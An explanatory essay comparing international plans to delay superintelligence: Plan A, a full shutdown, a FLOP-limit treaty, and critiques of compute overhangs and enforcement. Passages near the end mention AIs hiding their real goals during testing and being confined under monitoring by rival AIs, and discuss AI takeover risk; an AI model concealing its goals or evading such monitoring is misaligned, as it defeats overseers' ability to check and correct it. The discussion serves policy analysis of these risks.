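The scenario's 2029 deal may come too late. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), one of the authors writes that the plan looks very good if it starts a year before the Automated Coder, the AI that can do all of a company's coding. Starting after that milestone would make secret projects much more worrying. In November, however, the AI Futures Project forecast that a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, a 2029 deal would start more than a year after the Automated Coder. The authors favor starting as early as possible,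 though, and the plan does not require waiting for the next president.

People who don't expect superintelligence before 2040 have the opposite complaint, that the deal would require large sacrifices to delay something that isn't coming. Mowshowitz quotes a compromise from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't would agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appeared. Both groups could accept this because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

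### Two stricter designs

The scenario also describes Plan S, a full shutdown of progress in frontier AI. The scenario's authors take it seriously, and one wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". They mainly worry that it wouldn't last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a shutdown ended with little progress on safety, the race would resume where it had stopped. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make a long shutdown harder to enforce, so the authors want to use the time gained from a deal within a decade or two.

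Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people using AI to help with alignment research would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks the plan is most likely to succeed by producing evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

Soares's colleagues had already drafted a treaty for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China that would limit training runs by the number of computing operations (FLOP) they use:

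| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper limit would allow, and the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 500 times as much. Companies could keep running existing models.

The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed, the 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper one. So someone with a small unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to train a banned model.

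Limits on compute weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. At that pace, a training run just below the treaty's upper limit would match Grok 4 in less than six years. If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, it would take less than three. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The response to a country that openly defied the treaty would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its projects.

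The halt would last until developing superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. One condition for ending it might be that alignment research had a long record of solving its problems. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. If leaders prepared for a long halt and alignment turned out to be easy, they could end it early.

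| Design | Main restriction | Intended delay | Reason for that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Better algorithms | About 10 years | Treaties break down and secret projects advance |
| Plan S | Any advance in frontier AI | Open-ended; some supporters want more than 25 years | The world needs time to prepare |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training runs, chips and research | Possibly decades | Alignment may be very hard |

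The 2025 draft treaty was a plan for stopping before AI could do much of AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once such models exist, limiting training isn't enough, and governments would also have to control how people run the models, which is more intrusive. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that this point is close or has passed. A treaty that started today might therefore need stronger controls than the draft.

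### What would happen if Plan A collapsed

Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building chips. This creates a compute overhang, or unused capacity for faster progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this would make a collapse of the deal extremely dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates the size of the overhang from the AI Futures Project's own figures.

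In the story, the world's computing power grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, which adds up to roughly 100-fold. One more year at that rate and six slower years multiply it by about 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of $C$, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

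$$5^{\log_{10} C}$$

| When the deal collapses | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | Less than a day |

Software could add to the jump. Under Plan A, researchers publish new algorithms even if the governments then forbid companies to use them, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start one first if it suspected that another was about to.

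How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the deal holds and 90% if it collapses. If the risk without a deal is 50%, signing one reduces the overall risk as long as the chance of collapse is below 50%. If the risk without a deal is only 20%, the chance of collapse has to be below 12.5%. Forethought points out that a shortage of compute might prevent an intelligence explosion if nobody intervenes, in which case Plan A would create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

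Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centers to prevent violations of the deal, but Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Even if a violation were detected within days, the country breaking the deal might already have copied its best models elsewhere. It could also have troops ready to defend its data centers.

The greatest difficulty is that a government might not want to carry out its threat to destroy a cheating country's data centers. In a nuclear standoff, each country holds back because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, China is supposed to destroy American data centers if the US cheats, even though China expects to lose its own. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

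China would also end up further behind. In the story's 2040, the US has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the US has 80% of the older chips kept in storage and China has 8%. Destroying everything else would increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. China would go through with it only if its leaders still believed that a rapid intelligence explosion threatened everyone. Forethought suggests that governments could eventually let AI systems bomb the data centers automatically. That would remove the risk of hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

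### The authors' reply, and the case for restricting chips

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before it published the scenario. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the explosion would be faster if a deal broke down, and he made reversibility one of the plan's four principles for that reason. The project still prefers to advance through chips rather than algorithms, because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. It says the build-up makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable.

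A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts the largest numbers because some steps in research, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result, take time however many chips are available. That is a good reason to distrust the 600-fold figure, which extrapolates from an estimate for tenfold changes to a 10,000-fold one. The comment does less to answer the paper's overall objection, because even a 25-fold speed-up would leave governments about two weeks to respond to developments that might otherwise have taken a year.

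Forethought leans toward the reverse plan, in which governments ban new AI chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. No hardware overhang would build up, so the situation would be less dangerous if the pause collapsed, and the pause might be more stable. Changing course would also be easier, because governments would be more willing to allow chip production again than to destroy data centers they had spent years building.

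The reverse plan has two main drawbacks. First, companies with few chips would have more reason to develop models that reason in ways people can't read. Plenty of chips would let them get more capability from large models that reason in readable text, which people can monitor. Second, better software would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware. Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer, and one of Plan A's authors counts a version that limits chips among about five plans that can compete with the original.

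A commenter on the announcement thinks such a version could delay superintelligence by 15–30 years in many cases. In the model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about sixfold, so the delay would be that long only if superintelligence were three to six years away when the limit began.

Another commenter goes further and proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the factories' lithography machines. Rebuilding them would take an estimated 10–20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new deal if the first one broke down. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world that had destroyed many of its chips.

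### How the dangers would change

The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run secret Chinese effort could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal began, without giving the US clear evidence of a violation. Under Plan A, that share would shrink as the world's compute grew. A project that hid 1% of the world's chips and could get no more would have about 0.01% after 100-fold growth, whereas under a freeze on chips it would still have 1%. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the group doesn't want the deal to last too long.

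Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the scenario's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. Better algorithms would lower the number over time, so a long deal focused on chips also needs some limit on software.

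Plan A would also spread power. Several companies in several countries would reach the same level, so no single company or president could control the only army of expert AIs. But this would also give more actors the means to break the deal. If European data centers caught up, for instance, China could probably disable some of them and the United States others, so neither country could disable them all. China would also gain from published research and a larger share of the world's chips. Forethought fears that this would help China win a race if the deal collapsed, but it thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of China winning.

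A delay would give safety researchers years instead of months. Kokotajlo argues that they need the extra time because testing might not reveal a capable AI's real goals, which it could hide until it no longer had to. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do it in a few years. It would be hard to know whether those AIs were trustworthy, and Scher and colleagues think the first AIs capable of doing the work may be neither aligned nor controllable. Plan A proposes keeping them confined and having AIs from rival companies watch them. This may be enough to get useful work out of human-level AIs, but Plan A acknowledges that it wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

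It is less clear whether institutions would adapt. A commenter on the scenario imagines an American regulator with 200 employees that must judge every new training method in the world. In this example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper, competitors copy its method, and by the time the regulator is worried, the president is busy with a war. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The weakness is real, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a new algorithm is dangerous.

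A longer halt like the one in the treaty would give institutions decades of slower change. But governments would have to track chips and researchers throughout, and Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse those powers. They think racing to superintelligence carries a much greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control the technology. A longer halt would also expose people for more years to dangers that AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

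### Where diplomacy stands

No government has proposed anything close to Plan A. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on September 21, 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign the call at the time.

On November 9 France launched its own declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signers write that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and they promise mechanisms for shutting AI down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). They also promise outside testing "where appropriate"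 and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The two governments that Plan A depends on are still competing over chips. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports that in mid-November the US and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a deal would also need the cooperation of many other countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain and would want something in return. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centers that a foreign power had promised to destroy.

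Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, and the American think tank Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial discussions on AI since October 2019. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that official talks start with narrow technical risks and move on to red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. This is a realistic way to begin, but the process would be hard to finish before 2029, let alone 2027.

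UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to move faster. On November 23, he called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. If countries met his deadline, they would have a framework by November 2027, near the end of the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research.
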